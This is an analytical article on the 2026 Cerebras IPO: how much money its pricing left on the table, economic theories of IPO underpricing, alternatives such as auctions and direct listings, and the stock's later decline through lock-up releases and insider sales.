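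| Company | Year | Offer price | First close | First-day return | Money left on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 2026 | $135 | $160.75 | 19% | $14.5 billion |
| Visa | 2008 | $44 | $56.50 | 28% | $5.08 billion |
| Airbnb | 2020 | $68 | $144.71 | 113% | $3.94 billion |
| Cerebras | 2026 | $185 | $311.07 | 68% | $3.78 billion |
| Snowflake | 2020 | $120 | $253.93 | 112% | $3.75 billion |
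| Rivian | 2021 | $78 | $100.73 | 29% | $3.48 billion |
| Figma | 2025 | $33 | $115.50 | 250% | $3.0 billion |

Tully reports the same order for the first five when over-allotment shares are included, and only those five exceed $4 billion. Ritter excludes Alibaba because it sold certificates representing its shares, not ordinary shares. Alibaba left $8.3 billion on the table in 2014, so including it would move Cerebras from fourth place to fifth.

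Fortune (2020) put the money Snowflake gave up in its IPO at $4.88 billion, while Ritter put it at $3.75 billion. The higher figure fits if it includes the over-allotment shares and the shares that Berkshire Hathaway and Salesforce bought privately from Snowflake at the IPO price.

The ranking also does not adjust for inflation or the growth of the stock market. The 90 US IPOs that Ritter counted in 2025 left a combined $13.1 billion on the table. Cerebras left 29% as much, and SpaceX left more than all 90 combined.

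#### Figma

Figma, which makes design software, went public on 31 July 2025. Its first-day return was almost four times Cerebras's, but it left less money on the table because its IPO sold only about 37 million shares at $33. Existing holders sold most of those shares, so they bore much of the cost directly. In the Cerebras IPO, only the company sold shares, so all existing shareholders bore the cost in proportion to their holdings.

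Figma also shows how misleading a first close can be. The stock reached $122 on its second day and ended the next session at $88.60. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 it had lost more than 80% since its first day. If that drop is measured from the first close, the stock was below $23.10, more than 30% under its $33 offer price. An investor who bought at the offer price and held would have lost money, even though the shares had seemed far too cheap at that price.

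#### SpaceX and the record for 2026

Cerebras was the year's largest IPO for four weeks, until SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 on 11 June and raised $75.0 billion, 13.5 times as much. Renaissance Capital's *SpaceX prices record-setting $75 billion IPO at $135, as expected* (2026) called it the largest IPO ever worldwide, well ahead of Saudi Aramco, the second largest, which raised $25.6 billion in 2019. Cerebras was still among the largest US technology IPOs of recent years. Nolan and Goldman named only two larger recent high-profile listings, Uber in 2019 (roughly $8 billion) and Rivian in 2021 ($12 billion).

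SpaceX set a single price before its roadshow instead of starting with a range. Its 19% first-day return matched the long-run average, and many commentators praised the pricing. Tully disagreed because SpaceX left $16.7 billion on the table, including over-allotment shares, when it needed tens of billions for AI data centres.

That sum was only about 0.8% of SpaceX's market value, because the company sold such a small part of itself. For Cerebras, the figure was 6.4%. Its existing shareholders therefore gave up a much larger proportion of their wealth, even though the dollar amount was about a quarter of SpaceX's.

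### Views on the price

Smalera, writing in a newsletter from Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, took the first-day jump as a sign that Cerebras could have raised more money by pricing its shares higher. The newsletter gave the opening price as $385 instead of $350, which overstated the jump by 19 percentage points. The criticism doesn't depend on this error, because $350 is still well above the $185 IPO price.

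Bill Gurley, who was a partner at Benchmark for many years, is Silicon Valley's best-known critic of IPO pricing. He criticised the system again after Figma's IPO. The newsletter OnlyCFO agreed with many of his points but argued that a traditional IPO was still right for many companies. Neither was writing about Cerebras, although Benchmark was one of its largest investors.

Nicholas Smith of Renaissance Capital was closer to the banks' view. He had called $185 reasonable but thought the price was high once trading opened. If he was right, $185 was not too low, and first-day buyers paid too much.

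Frank Slootman, Snowflake's chief executive at the time, made a similar defence of its IPO price to Fortune in 2020. He said Snowflake had wanted large, steady institutional shareholders, who would not pay the highest price, and he dismissed the later trading as the "frothy, opportunistic retail side." Wanting steady shareholders is a reason to accept some discount, but hardly one as large as Snowflake's, because a company can choose them at $180 as well as at $120 if enough of them will pay the higher price.

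Andrew Feldman, the Cerebras chief executive, explained his reasons for going public in No Priors' *The Story Behind Cerebras’ $63 Billion IPO* (2026), a podcast published a week after the first trading day. They included slightly reducing the company's cost of capital and gaining credibility with large US companies, which like to do business with public companies whose books they can inspect. He said the IPO let Cerebras "graduate from corporate adolescence to corporate adulthood."

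A low offer price works against the first of these aims, because Cerebras had to give up more of the company for each dollar it raised. It does little harm to the second, and a very strong first day of trading may even have helped by making the company better known. Cerebras could also have used more money. Feldman said on the same podcast that it would try to increase manufacturing tenfold that year.

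### Why companies sell for less than the market will pay

Economists have offered several explanations for low IPO prices. More than one can apply to the same offering.

#### Uninformed buyers need a discount

Kevin Rock's *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986) starts from the fact that some investors know more than others. Informed investors order shares only in good companies, which leaves uninformed investors with few shares in the good IPOs and plenty in the bad ones.

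Suppose two companies each sell shares at $10. One company's shares are worth $12 and the other's $8, so $10 is fair on average. An uninformed investor orders 100 shares of each. She gets only 50 of the $12 shares, because informed investors want them too, and all 100 of the $8 shares. She gains $100 on the first and loses $200 on the second. She breaks even only if both companies charge $9.33, and at that price the average first-day return is 7%.

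Francis Koh and Terry Walter tested the idea in Singapore, where companies rationed IPO shares by ballot and the odds were public. In their 1989 study, the average first-day return was 27%, but it fell to about 1% once they allowed for an investor's chance of receiving shares. Ritter's US averages fit the same pattern, since an investor who receives every share ordered in IPOs priced below their range, and almost none in those priced above it, earns far less than 19%.

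Cerebras had risks that could frighten uninformed investors, including its dependence on two related customers. But Rock's argument applies only if a company needs uninformed investors in order to sell all its shares. Institutions had ordered many times the number of shares on offer, and anyone reading the news could see that the IPO was sought after. Fear of being left with a bad company might explain a discount of a few per cent, but it cannot explain why investors paid $185 for shares that closed at $311.07.

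#### Investors want payment for revealing demand

*How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt, 1989) examines what large investors tell the banks. A fund that thinks a company is worth a great deal has a reason to hide that opinion, because revealing it would raise the price the fund pays. The bank therefore has to make honesty more profitable, which it does by giving honest funds more shares and raising the price less than their information would justify.

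In an invented example, a fund believes a share is worth $240. If it keeps quiet, the price is $160 and the fund gets 100,000 shares, for an expected profit of $8 million. If it reveals its view, the bank raises the price to $185 and sells it 300,000 shares, for an expected profit of $16.5 million. At any price above about $213, the fund would expect to earn more by keeping quiet, so the bank has to price the shares well below $240 to reward the fund for its information.

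The theory predicts that the offer price will rise on good news but not by enough, so IPOs priced above their range will have the biggest first-day returns. Kathleen Weiss Hanley found this pattern in *The Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings and the Partial Adjustment Phenomenon* (1993). In every period in Ritter's data since 1980, companies that priced above their range had the biggest first-day returns.

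Cerebras fits the pattern well. Its first close was $191.07 above the $120 midpoint of the first price range, while the offer price was $65 above it, or 34% of the way. Cerebras also required institutions to submit limit orders, which reveal the kind of information that banks must pay for under the theory.

The size of the payment is harder to justify. Funds had no reason to demand payment for information that was already public, and by 8 May the press had reported heavy oversubscription and a cryptocurrency market was pricing the stock at $280 to $300. The theory also requires that the banks gave the most shares to the funds that revealed the most information, but outsiders can't check this because Cerebras's allocations are not public.

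#### Good news makes the loss easier to accept

Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter used prospect theory to answer the question in the title of their 2002 paper, *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table in IPOs?* The theory holds that people judge gains and losses against a starting point. For founders and early investors, that starting point is the outcome they had expected. The IPOs that leave the most money on the table are usually those in which demand turned out far stronger than expected, so the owners learn that they lost money through a low price just as they learn that they are much richer than they had thought.

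At Cerebras, for example, the 185.1 million existing shares were worth $22.2 billion at the $120 midpoint of the first price range. Ten days after the company published that range, the shares closed at a value of $57.6 billion. Their owners had gained $35.4 billion, more than nine times the $3.78 billion they had given up.

On the same comparison, Benchmark's stake was worth about $2.1 billion at $120 and, according to Axios, $5.5 billion at the first close. Even without a further $356 million, that was one of the best days in the firm's history.

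This theory would predict Feldman's good humour on the podcast, but his mood is weak evidence for it, because a chief executive has little to gain from calling his own IPO a mistake when new shareholders and customers are listening. The theory also explains only why owners tolerate a low price, not why banks propose one.

Loughran and Ritter also challenged the view that banks set low offer prices to pay investors for information. They found that offer prices adjust only partly to public news, such as a rise in the whole stock market during the roadshow. Banks don't need to buy that news. Prices would adjust this way if owners who were already pleased with the price bargained less hard.

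#### Banks favour their clients

A bank can earn money from a low IPO price if the funds that receive shares send it other business. Tully raised this possibility for SpaceX, saying that funds might steer trading commissions to the banks as a reward for their allocations.

The fee gives the banks only a little reason to resist this temptation. Cerebras's banks earned about 2.35 cents for each additional dollar they charged investors. If their clients returned more than 2.35 cents of each dollar of IPO profit through commissions or other business, the banks made more money at the lower price. Selling 30 million shares at $311.07 instead of $185 would have raised the banks' fee by $88.9 million, while the clients' profit at $185 was $3.78 billion.

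There is good evidence that such exchanges have happened, including the Credit Suisse First Boston case of 2002. The economist Jonathan Reuter also found in *Are IPO Allocations for Sale?* (2006) that mutual fund companies that paid more commissions to a bank tended to hold more of the bank's underpriced IPOs. The funds may have been buying allocations with commissions, or banks may know their regular customers better and trust their orders more.

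No public evidence shows that Cerebras's banks allocated shares in exchange for commissions, but the banks had a legitimate business reason to keep large investors happy. Morgan Stanley and Citigroup were also underwriting the SpaceX IPO, which would need buyers for $75 billion of stock four weeks later. Funds that had just made money on Cerebras were likely to consider the next offer. Cerebras's shareholders gained nothing from this goodwill unless they also had an interest in SpaceX.

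The banks had reasons to want a higher price and reasons to want a lower one. An AI company choosing underwriters for its own IPO could ask why they had left $3.78 billion on the table, or it could see a popular stock with delighted investors.

#### Eager individual buyers lift the first-day price

In *Hot Markets, Investor Sentiment, and IPO Pricing* (2006), Alexander Ljungqvist, Vikram Nanda and Rajdeep Singh question the closing price rather than the offer price. They assume that some individual investors are too optimistic about new companies. These investors don't all arrive at once, so selling them every share on the first day would push down the price. The company therefore sells to institutions, which hold the stock and resell it gradually as more optimistic investors arrive.

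The institutions take a risk because the enthusiasm may end before they sell. Suppose a fund expects to resell its shares for an average of $250 if the enthusiasm lasts and $100 if it fades, and gives the first outcome a 60% chance. Its expected resale price is $190, so at $185 its expected profit is only $5 a share, even if the first trades take place far above $185.

On this account, some of the money left on the table pays institutions for taking a risk that the company would otherwise have to take. The company could not have raised the rest, because so few people were willing to pay the first-day price.

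Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy* interpreted the first day as a sign of individual investors' enthusiasm for AI. The theory also predicts that stocks with an inflated first-day price will later do badly. By 11 November, Cerebras was about 45% below its offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). The fall alone is weak support for the theory, since it may reflect news that nobody had in May.

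Two facts fit this explanation less well. Exchanges do not publish which trades come from individuals, and at least one well-known buyer that day, ARK, was a professional fund manager. The institutions could also have avoided much of the risk by selling quickly. The stock never traded below $300 in the first session, so a fund could have sold a modest holding at any point in it for a profit of at least 62%.

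The theories of Benveniste and Spindt and of Loughran and Ritter explain the most about this deal, because both predict a sharply higher offer price followed by a large jump, as happened with Cerebras. Overeager buyers probably also account for some of the gap between $185 and $311.07. The amount matters because only the rest of the gap is money Cerebras could have had.

### Selling the shares by auction

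An auction largely takes the choice of price away from the banks. Investors bid a price for a given number of shares. The seller ranks the bids from highest to lowest and finds the highest price at which they cover the whole offering. Everyone who bid at least that much pays that price. If investors had bid $230 or more for 30 million Cerebras shares, the price would have been $230, even for someone who had bid $400.

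Google's IPO in August 2004 is the most famous example. Google first suggested a range of $108 to $135, but demand was weaker than expected, so it cut the range and the number of shares, then sold at $85. The stock closed at $100.33, a first-day return of 18% that left $301 million on the table, according to Ritter. The return was close to the long-run average for ordinary IPOs and above the 12.3% average for 2004.

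Other companies that used auctions had very mixed results:

- Andover.net, an internet company, rose 252% in December 1999, from $18 to $63.38.
- Morningstar, the investment research firm, rose 8% in 2005.
- Interactive Brokers rose 4% in 2007.
- Rackspace, a web hosting company, fell 20% in 2008.

Several of these returns are small, which suggests that auctions can set prices closer to the market price. Andover.net shows that they do not always do so in a hot market. The companies also chose to hold auctions, and a company that expects very high demand might choose differently.

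Auctions have a weakness that would have mattered for Cerebras. All winning bidders pay the same price, so an investor who wants to be sure of getting shares can bid very high and trust others to set a sensible price. If many people do this, the price rises beyond what careful investors would pay, and the stock may fall immediately. Careful investors may also stay away, because they have less reason to spend weeks studying a company when the bank cannot reward them with a larger allocation.

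A Cerebras auction open to the public would probably have raised more than $5.55 billion. It might also have sold shares at $280 or $300 to thousands of people, all of whom would have been losing money by Friday if the price had still closed at $279.72 or lower. The limit orders gave the banks much of the information an auction collects, while leaving them free to choose a lower price. Cerebras could have used those orders to set a higher price without changing the type of sale.

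### Listing directly on the exchange

In a direct listing, existing holders sell their shares in the exchange's opening auction, with no offer price or allocation. Banks advise but do not buy and resell the shares. Tully argues that this eliminates the first-day jump and lets sellers get the full price investors will pay, and he cites Spotify and Palantir as examples.

A fair comparison is between the first close and the opening price. News reports often use the reference price that the exchange publishes before trading, but nobody buys at that price.

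| Company | Year | Opening price | First close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | 2018 | $165.90 | $149.01 | −10% |
| Slack | 2019 | $38.50 | $38.62 | 0% |
| Palantir | 2020 | $10.00 | $9.50 | −5% |
| Roblox | 2021 | $64.50 | $69.50 | +8% |
| Coinbase | 2021 | $381.00 | $328.28 | −14% |

No one in these listings received cheap shares the night before. But an opening auction can still misprice shares, and buyers at the open lost money in three of the five listings. Cerebras fell 11% from its opening price to its close, similar to the declines at Spotify and Coinbase.

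If Cerebras had gone public through a direct listing with no lock-up, as Spotify did, holders of up to 185.1 million shares could have sold from the start, instead of holders of 37 million. With so many potential sellers, the stock would probably have opened well below $350. Employees and early investors could have sold at the market price on the first day, but the company would have lost control over when they sold.

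The main obstacle was that Cerebras wanted to raise billions of dollars, and none of the five companies in the table sold new shares in its listing. US exchanges have since allowed companies to do this, but few have. The rules also cap the opening price at 80% above the top of the price range in the prospectus. Cerebras's last range was $150 to $160, so its cap would have been $288. If bids had produced a higher price, Cerebras would have needed a new range before the sale could go ahead.

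Companies that choose a direct listing can raise money privately first. Roblox sold $520 million of shares at $45 in January 2021, two months before its stock opened at $64.50. The discount then goes to private investors instead of IPO investors, and it can be large. Cerebras sold about 11.2 million Series H shares for $89.02 each in the winter before its IPO, and by the close of the first day of trading they were worth $2.5 billion more than the buyers had paid. Those buyers had taken more risk and waited months for their profit, but the round cost existing shareholders more per dollar raised than the IPO did.

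## How the share price moved after the first day

Cerebras's highest close so far was on its first day of trading. The next highest was $303.63 on 19 May, its fourth day. On 1 December it closed at about $116.77, 37% below the offer price.

| Date, 2026 | Close | Against the $185 offer price | Against the $311.07 first close | Against the $350 opening price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | $296.65 | +60% | −5% | −15% |
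| 19 May | $303.63 | +64% | −2% | −13% |
| 29 May | $236.99 | +28% | −24% | −32% |
| 5 June | $201.01 | +9% | −35% | −43% |
| 30 June | $221.00 | +19% | −29% | −37% |
| 31 July | $198.71 | +7% | −36% | −43% |
| 12 August | about $262 | +42% | −16% | −25% |
| 31 August | $184.24 | −0.4% | −41% | −47% |
| 30 September | $177.65 | −4% | −43% | −49% |
| 30 October | $109.18 | −41% | −65% | −69% |
| 4 November | $91.85 | −50% | −70% | −74% |
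| 12 November | $97.75 | −47% | −69% | −72% |
| 30 November | $99.56 | −46% | −68% | −72% |
| 1 December | about $116.77 | −37% | −62% | −67% |

The closes up to 5 June come from YCharts, and the month-end closes from June to October come from Digrin, another price-data site. The last figure is calculated by applying the next day's 17.29% rise, reported in the Chinese business news article *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (第一财经, 2026), to the $99.56 close in *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (EconoTimes, 2026).

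Published losses differ widely because they are measured from different prices. Equibles' market data page *CBRS · Cerebras Systems Inc* (2026) gives a six-month return of −70% for 4 November, measured from the first day's closing price. Investors who had paid the offer price were down 50%.

### The first six weeks

Cerebras's share price swung sharply after the IPO, although the company published no results between then and 23 June. The stock closed up or down by at least 9% on six of the nine trading days from 27 May to 8 June. Few shares were free to trade, and daily volume had fallen from 33.5 million shares on the first day to about 4 million in early June.

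The largest of these moves was an 18% rise on 8 June. Underwriters' analysts customarily wait 25 days after an IPO before publishing research on the stock. 8 June was the first trading day after that wait, so favourable first reports may explain the rise.

Cerebras shares closed at an average of $252 over the 19 trading days to 10 June. Their 30-day average therefore almost certainly passed the roughly $180 needed to give OpenAI the right to another 5.6 million shares under its warrant.

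### Three earnings reports

Cerebras reported its first-quarter results after trading ended on 23 June. Revenue of $193 million beat the $181 million analysts had expected, but the loss of 22 cents a share was worse than the 16 cents they had forecast. Investors reacted mainly to the outlook for gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after direct costs, according to *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* (Wheatley, 2026). Cerebras expected its core gross margin, which excludes items such as stock compensation, to fall from 46.5% to between 36% and 38%. On the $194 million of revenue it forecast for the second quarter, that drop meant about $18 million less gross profit.

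The stock fell 10% in after-hours trading, to about $202. The next day the loss grew to 19% and the stock fell below its $185 IPO price for the first time, according to *Cerebras跌幅扩大至19% 跌破IPO发行价* (2026), a Chinese market bulletin that 东方财富网 published eleven minutes before the close.

The price had recovered to about $262 by 12 August, when Cerebras reported its second-quarter results. The company beat its own forecasts, with core revenue of $209.9 million and a core gross margin of 41%. Core revenue is the company's own measure and, among other adjustments, adds back the cost of warrants given to customers. Accounting rules deduct that cost from revenue. Under those rules, revenue was $180.1 million and the net loss was $450.5 million, including $377.0 million of stock compensation.

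The next morning the stock was down 11% at $232.98. *Cerebras (CBRS) Drops 11% After Q2 2026 Earnings Miss* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) attributed the fall to results below expectations, which may have been unusually high because the stock had risen 32% since the end of July.

The third report, on 12 November, instead lifted the shares. Cerebras lost 67 cents a share, against an expected 14 cents, and revenue of $210.8 million was slightly below forecasts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). But the company forecast fourth-quarter core revenue of $310 million to $330 million and aimed to triple revenue in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026). *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) attributed part of the rise to a new cloud deal with Microsoft.

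Before trading opened on 13 November, the stock was up 17% at $114.79, according to Tiger Trade's *Cerebras Systems* (2026). Around 25 November it was at $88.78, just below the $89.02 investors had paid in the Series H round the previous winter.

### Company news and the fall in AI stocks

The stock reportedly closed at $166.43 around 2 October, after a report that an OpenAI product ran on Nvidia chips. The report matters because much of Cerebras's expected revenue depends on OpenAI. The stock had already closed below the $185 offer price before then. Its lowest close up to 19 August was $168.52, according to Equibles, and it ended both August and September below $185.

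The general fall in AI stocks that autumn can't explain why Cerebras first dropped below $185, because Nvidia's shares did not peak until October, but it probably explains much of the later decline. Equibles' figures imply a Cerebras price of about $175 on 7 October. By 11 November the stock had fallen 42% to $101.08, and Nvidia was 29% below its October peak, according to EconoTimes. A 29% fall would have taken Cerebras to about $124.

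Company news may not explain all of the remaining $23. Shares in a young company with little profit usually fall further than Nvidia's when investors turn against the whole industry. But between 19 August and 4 November, Cerebras lost 57%, while Nvidia lost about 8%, Broadcom 10% and TSMC 4%, judging by the returns Equibles lists for those three.

The stock rose on 1 December because Cerebras and NVIDIA (2026) announced a multiyear partnership to speed up AI agents. Nvidia's chips will process the user's prompt and Cerebras's machines will generate the answer. The stock was up about 26% during the day (BNN Bloomberg, *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership*, 2026) but lost about a third of that gain by the close.

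### Releasing the locked-up shares in stages

While the price was falling, more and more shares became free to sell. Cerebras set out the schedule in its prospectus. After the two small employee releases on the first and second days, it provided for:

- up to about 27.7 million shares on the second trading day after first-quarter results, which was 25 June.
- up to about 36.4 million on the second trading day after second-quarter results, which was 14 August.
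- up to about 14.6 million on each of 19 August, 2 September and 16 September.
- up to about 19.4 million on each of 30 September, 14 October and 28 October.
- everything else on the second trading day after third-quarter results or 180 days after the date of the prospectus, whichever came first.

Cerebras did not report its third quarter until 12 November, so the 180-day limit applied and the lock-up ended on 9 November.

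An estimated 47 million shares were left for the final release on 9 November. The prospectus gives no number for that release, so this estimate is based on its percentages. The 36.4 million shares released in August were 16.7% of the eligible total, so that total was about 218 million, including some stock options and awards. The earlier releases added up to 78.5%, which left 21.5% for November.

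#### Why use stages?

A single release date would have freed all 218 million shares for sale at once, more than six times the number sold in the IPO. Investors who expect that many shares to reach the market may sell beforehand, which can push the price down sharply even if few of the existing holders sell. Cerebras's dated releases were much easier for the market to absorb because each equalled about two days' normal trading.

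Releasing shares in stages also lets a company time releases to follow its results, when buyers have up-to-date figures and insiders are less likely to know something the public doesn't. A fixed date can fall at a bad time. The last Cerebras release came three days before the third-quarter results, when many companies bar employees from trading.

The drawback is that the selling pressure can last for months. From mid-August to the end of October, more Cerebras shares became available for sale every two weeks, so a fund that wanted to buy had some reason to wait for the next release.

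Early releases also favour existing holders over new investors when the price is falling. Someone who sold in the days after the 14 August release got around $220 a share. If the only release date had been 9 November, the same person would have got about $100.

#### Other limits on selling

A release did not automatically let everyone sell. Under Rule 144, an SEC rule on reselling shares bought privately, investors generally had to hold their shares for at least six months before selling them. Series H investors had bought in January and February, so they could not use the rule to sell when the June release came.

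Directors and senior officers could use the rule only once Cerebras had been filing public reports for 90 days. Cerebras' *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026) gave some of them an earlier way to sell by registering 6.8 million shares that directors, officers, other staff and consultants could resell when the lock-up allowed.

Rule 144 also caps how much each of these insiders can sell in any three months at 1% of the Class A shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. The cap hardly restricted Cerebras insiders, because investors were trading about 43 million shares a week that autumn.

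### Did the price fall around each release?

The table uses the nearest prices before and after each release, over windows ranging from a few days to several weeks. Prices marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes or, for 27 October, from the value of a proposed insider sale.

| Release | Shares, up to | Price before | Price after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 27.7 million | about $182, late on 24 June | $221.00, 30 June | +21% |
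| 14 August | 36.4 million | $232.98, early on 13 August | $220.01, 18 August | −6% |
| 19 August | 14.6 million | $220.01, 18 August | $209.85, 20 August | −5% |
| 2, 16 and 30 September | 48.6 million in total | $184.24, 31 August | $177.65, 30 September | −4% |
| 14 October | 19.4 million | about $175, 7 October | about $108, 27 October | −38% |
| 28 October | 19.4 million | about $108, 27 October | $109.18, 30 October | +1% |
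| 9 November | about 47 million | about $90, 6 November | $101.08, 11 November | +13% |

The price rose after the first large release and across the final one, which was the largest. Nvidia fell 6.9% over the same days in November, so a rising market does not explain the second rise. But employees may have been unable to sell until the results came out, which would have reduced the number of shares that could actually be sold that week.

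The extra shares released in August may have pushed the price down, but investors were also still reacting to the second-quarter results. The stock kept falling after 20 August and was at $197.86 the next day, according to Investing.com. The October fall was far too large for 19.4 million shares to explain, and AI stocks in general were falling too.

There is little sign that the release dates themselves caused the falls. The stock lost more than half its value between June and November, so it would have fallen around most dates. The schedule had been public since May, so investors could have allowed for it long before the shares were released.

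The releases may have had a slower effect by giving short sellers more shares to borrow. The number of shares sold short rose from 12.9 million in Equibles' August figures to 19.9 million in early November. Short selling could also have increased because investors became more pessimistic for other reasons.

### Sales by insiders

Directors, senior officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of a company's shares must report their trades to the SEC, normally within two business days. Based on these filings, Equibles counted $37.5 million of net sales by Cerebras insiders in the 90 days to 19 August, and $259.2 million in the 90 days to 4 November. Both times it listed five sellers and no buyers. InsiderTrades' *CBRS Insider Trading* (2026) gave a total of $415.3 million by 12 November.

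The insiders' sales were too small to have moved the price much by themselves. Investors traded $1.77 billion of Cerebras stock on 12 November alone, more than four times what the insiders had sold since the IPO. The insider totals exclude sales by most employees and by any early investor with a smaller stake and no board seat.

Insiders often sell under a Rule 10b5-1 plan. They set the amounts, dates or prices in advance, while they have no inside information, and a broker later carries out the sales. A planned sale is therefore weak evidence of what the insider thought of the stock on the day. Each filing has a box showing whether a sale followed such a plan, but these totals combine planned and unplanned sales.

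Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days between adopting a trading plan and making the first sale under it. Anyone who adopted one on the first day of trading could not have used it before 12 August. This wait and the larger releases from the lock-up may partly explain why reported sales rose so much after that date. Some sales may also have been to pay tax on stock awards, which the lock-up specifically allowed.

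All the reported trades were sales. People who have most of their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some of it, whatever they expect the price to do, so these sales are only limited evidence of pessimism.

### What later prices can show about the offer price

By December, investors who had bought at the $185 offer price and held were losing money. That doesn't show the offer price was right or too high, because Cerebras and its banks set it on 13 May, when they could not have known about the margin forecast in June, OpenAI's reported use of Nvidia chips or the fall in AI stocks that autumn.

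The share price fell even though Cerebras raised its forecast of core revenue for 2026 twice, from $855–865 million in June to $880–890 million in August and $940–960 million in November. Investors were therefore paying much less for each dollar of expected revenue than they had in May.

The $185 price also depended on sales much further ahead. The multiples Nicholas Smith of Renaissance Capital gave in May implied 2028 sales of about $6 billion to $9 billion. If Cerebras triples its revenue in 2027 as planned, to about $2.9 billion, it would still have to at least double that in 2028 to reach this range. In December, analysts still thought the shares were worth more than the offer price, with a median price target of $207, BNN Bloomberg reported. The average target in August had been about $292.

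Prices from the first few weeks are better evidence than later prices of whether the offer price was right, because less had changed since the sale. The lowest close from 14 May to 10 June was $201.01, which suggests that Cerebras could have charged somewhat more than $185, unless a scarcity of shares was keeping the price up.

The stock closed 42% above its $185 offer price on 12 August, when up to 67 million shares were free to trade, almost twice as many as investors had bought in the IPO. A shortage of shares alone is therefore unlikely to have kept the price above $185. This evidence is imperfect because investors had three more months of news by August than at the IPO, and many holders who were free to sell may have chosen not to.

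The later fall could strengthen the case for a higher offer price, at least for shareholders who owned Cerebras before the IPO. At the 1 December close, the 34.5 million shares sold in May were worth $2.35 billion less than investors had paid. If Cerebras had sold the original 30 million shares at $250, it would have raised another $1.95 billion and kept the money whatever happened to the stock.

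The IPO investors would then have been down 53% instead of 37%. They would have had more reason to sue if they thought the prospectus had misled them, and less reason to buy the next time Cerebras needed money.
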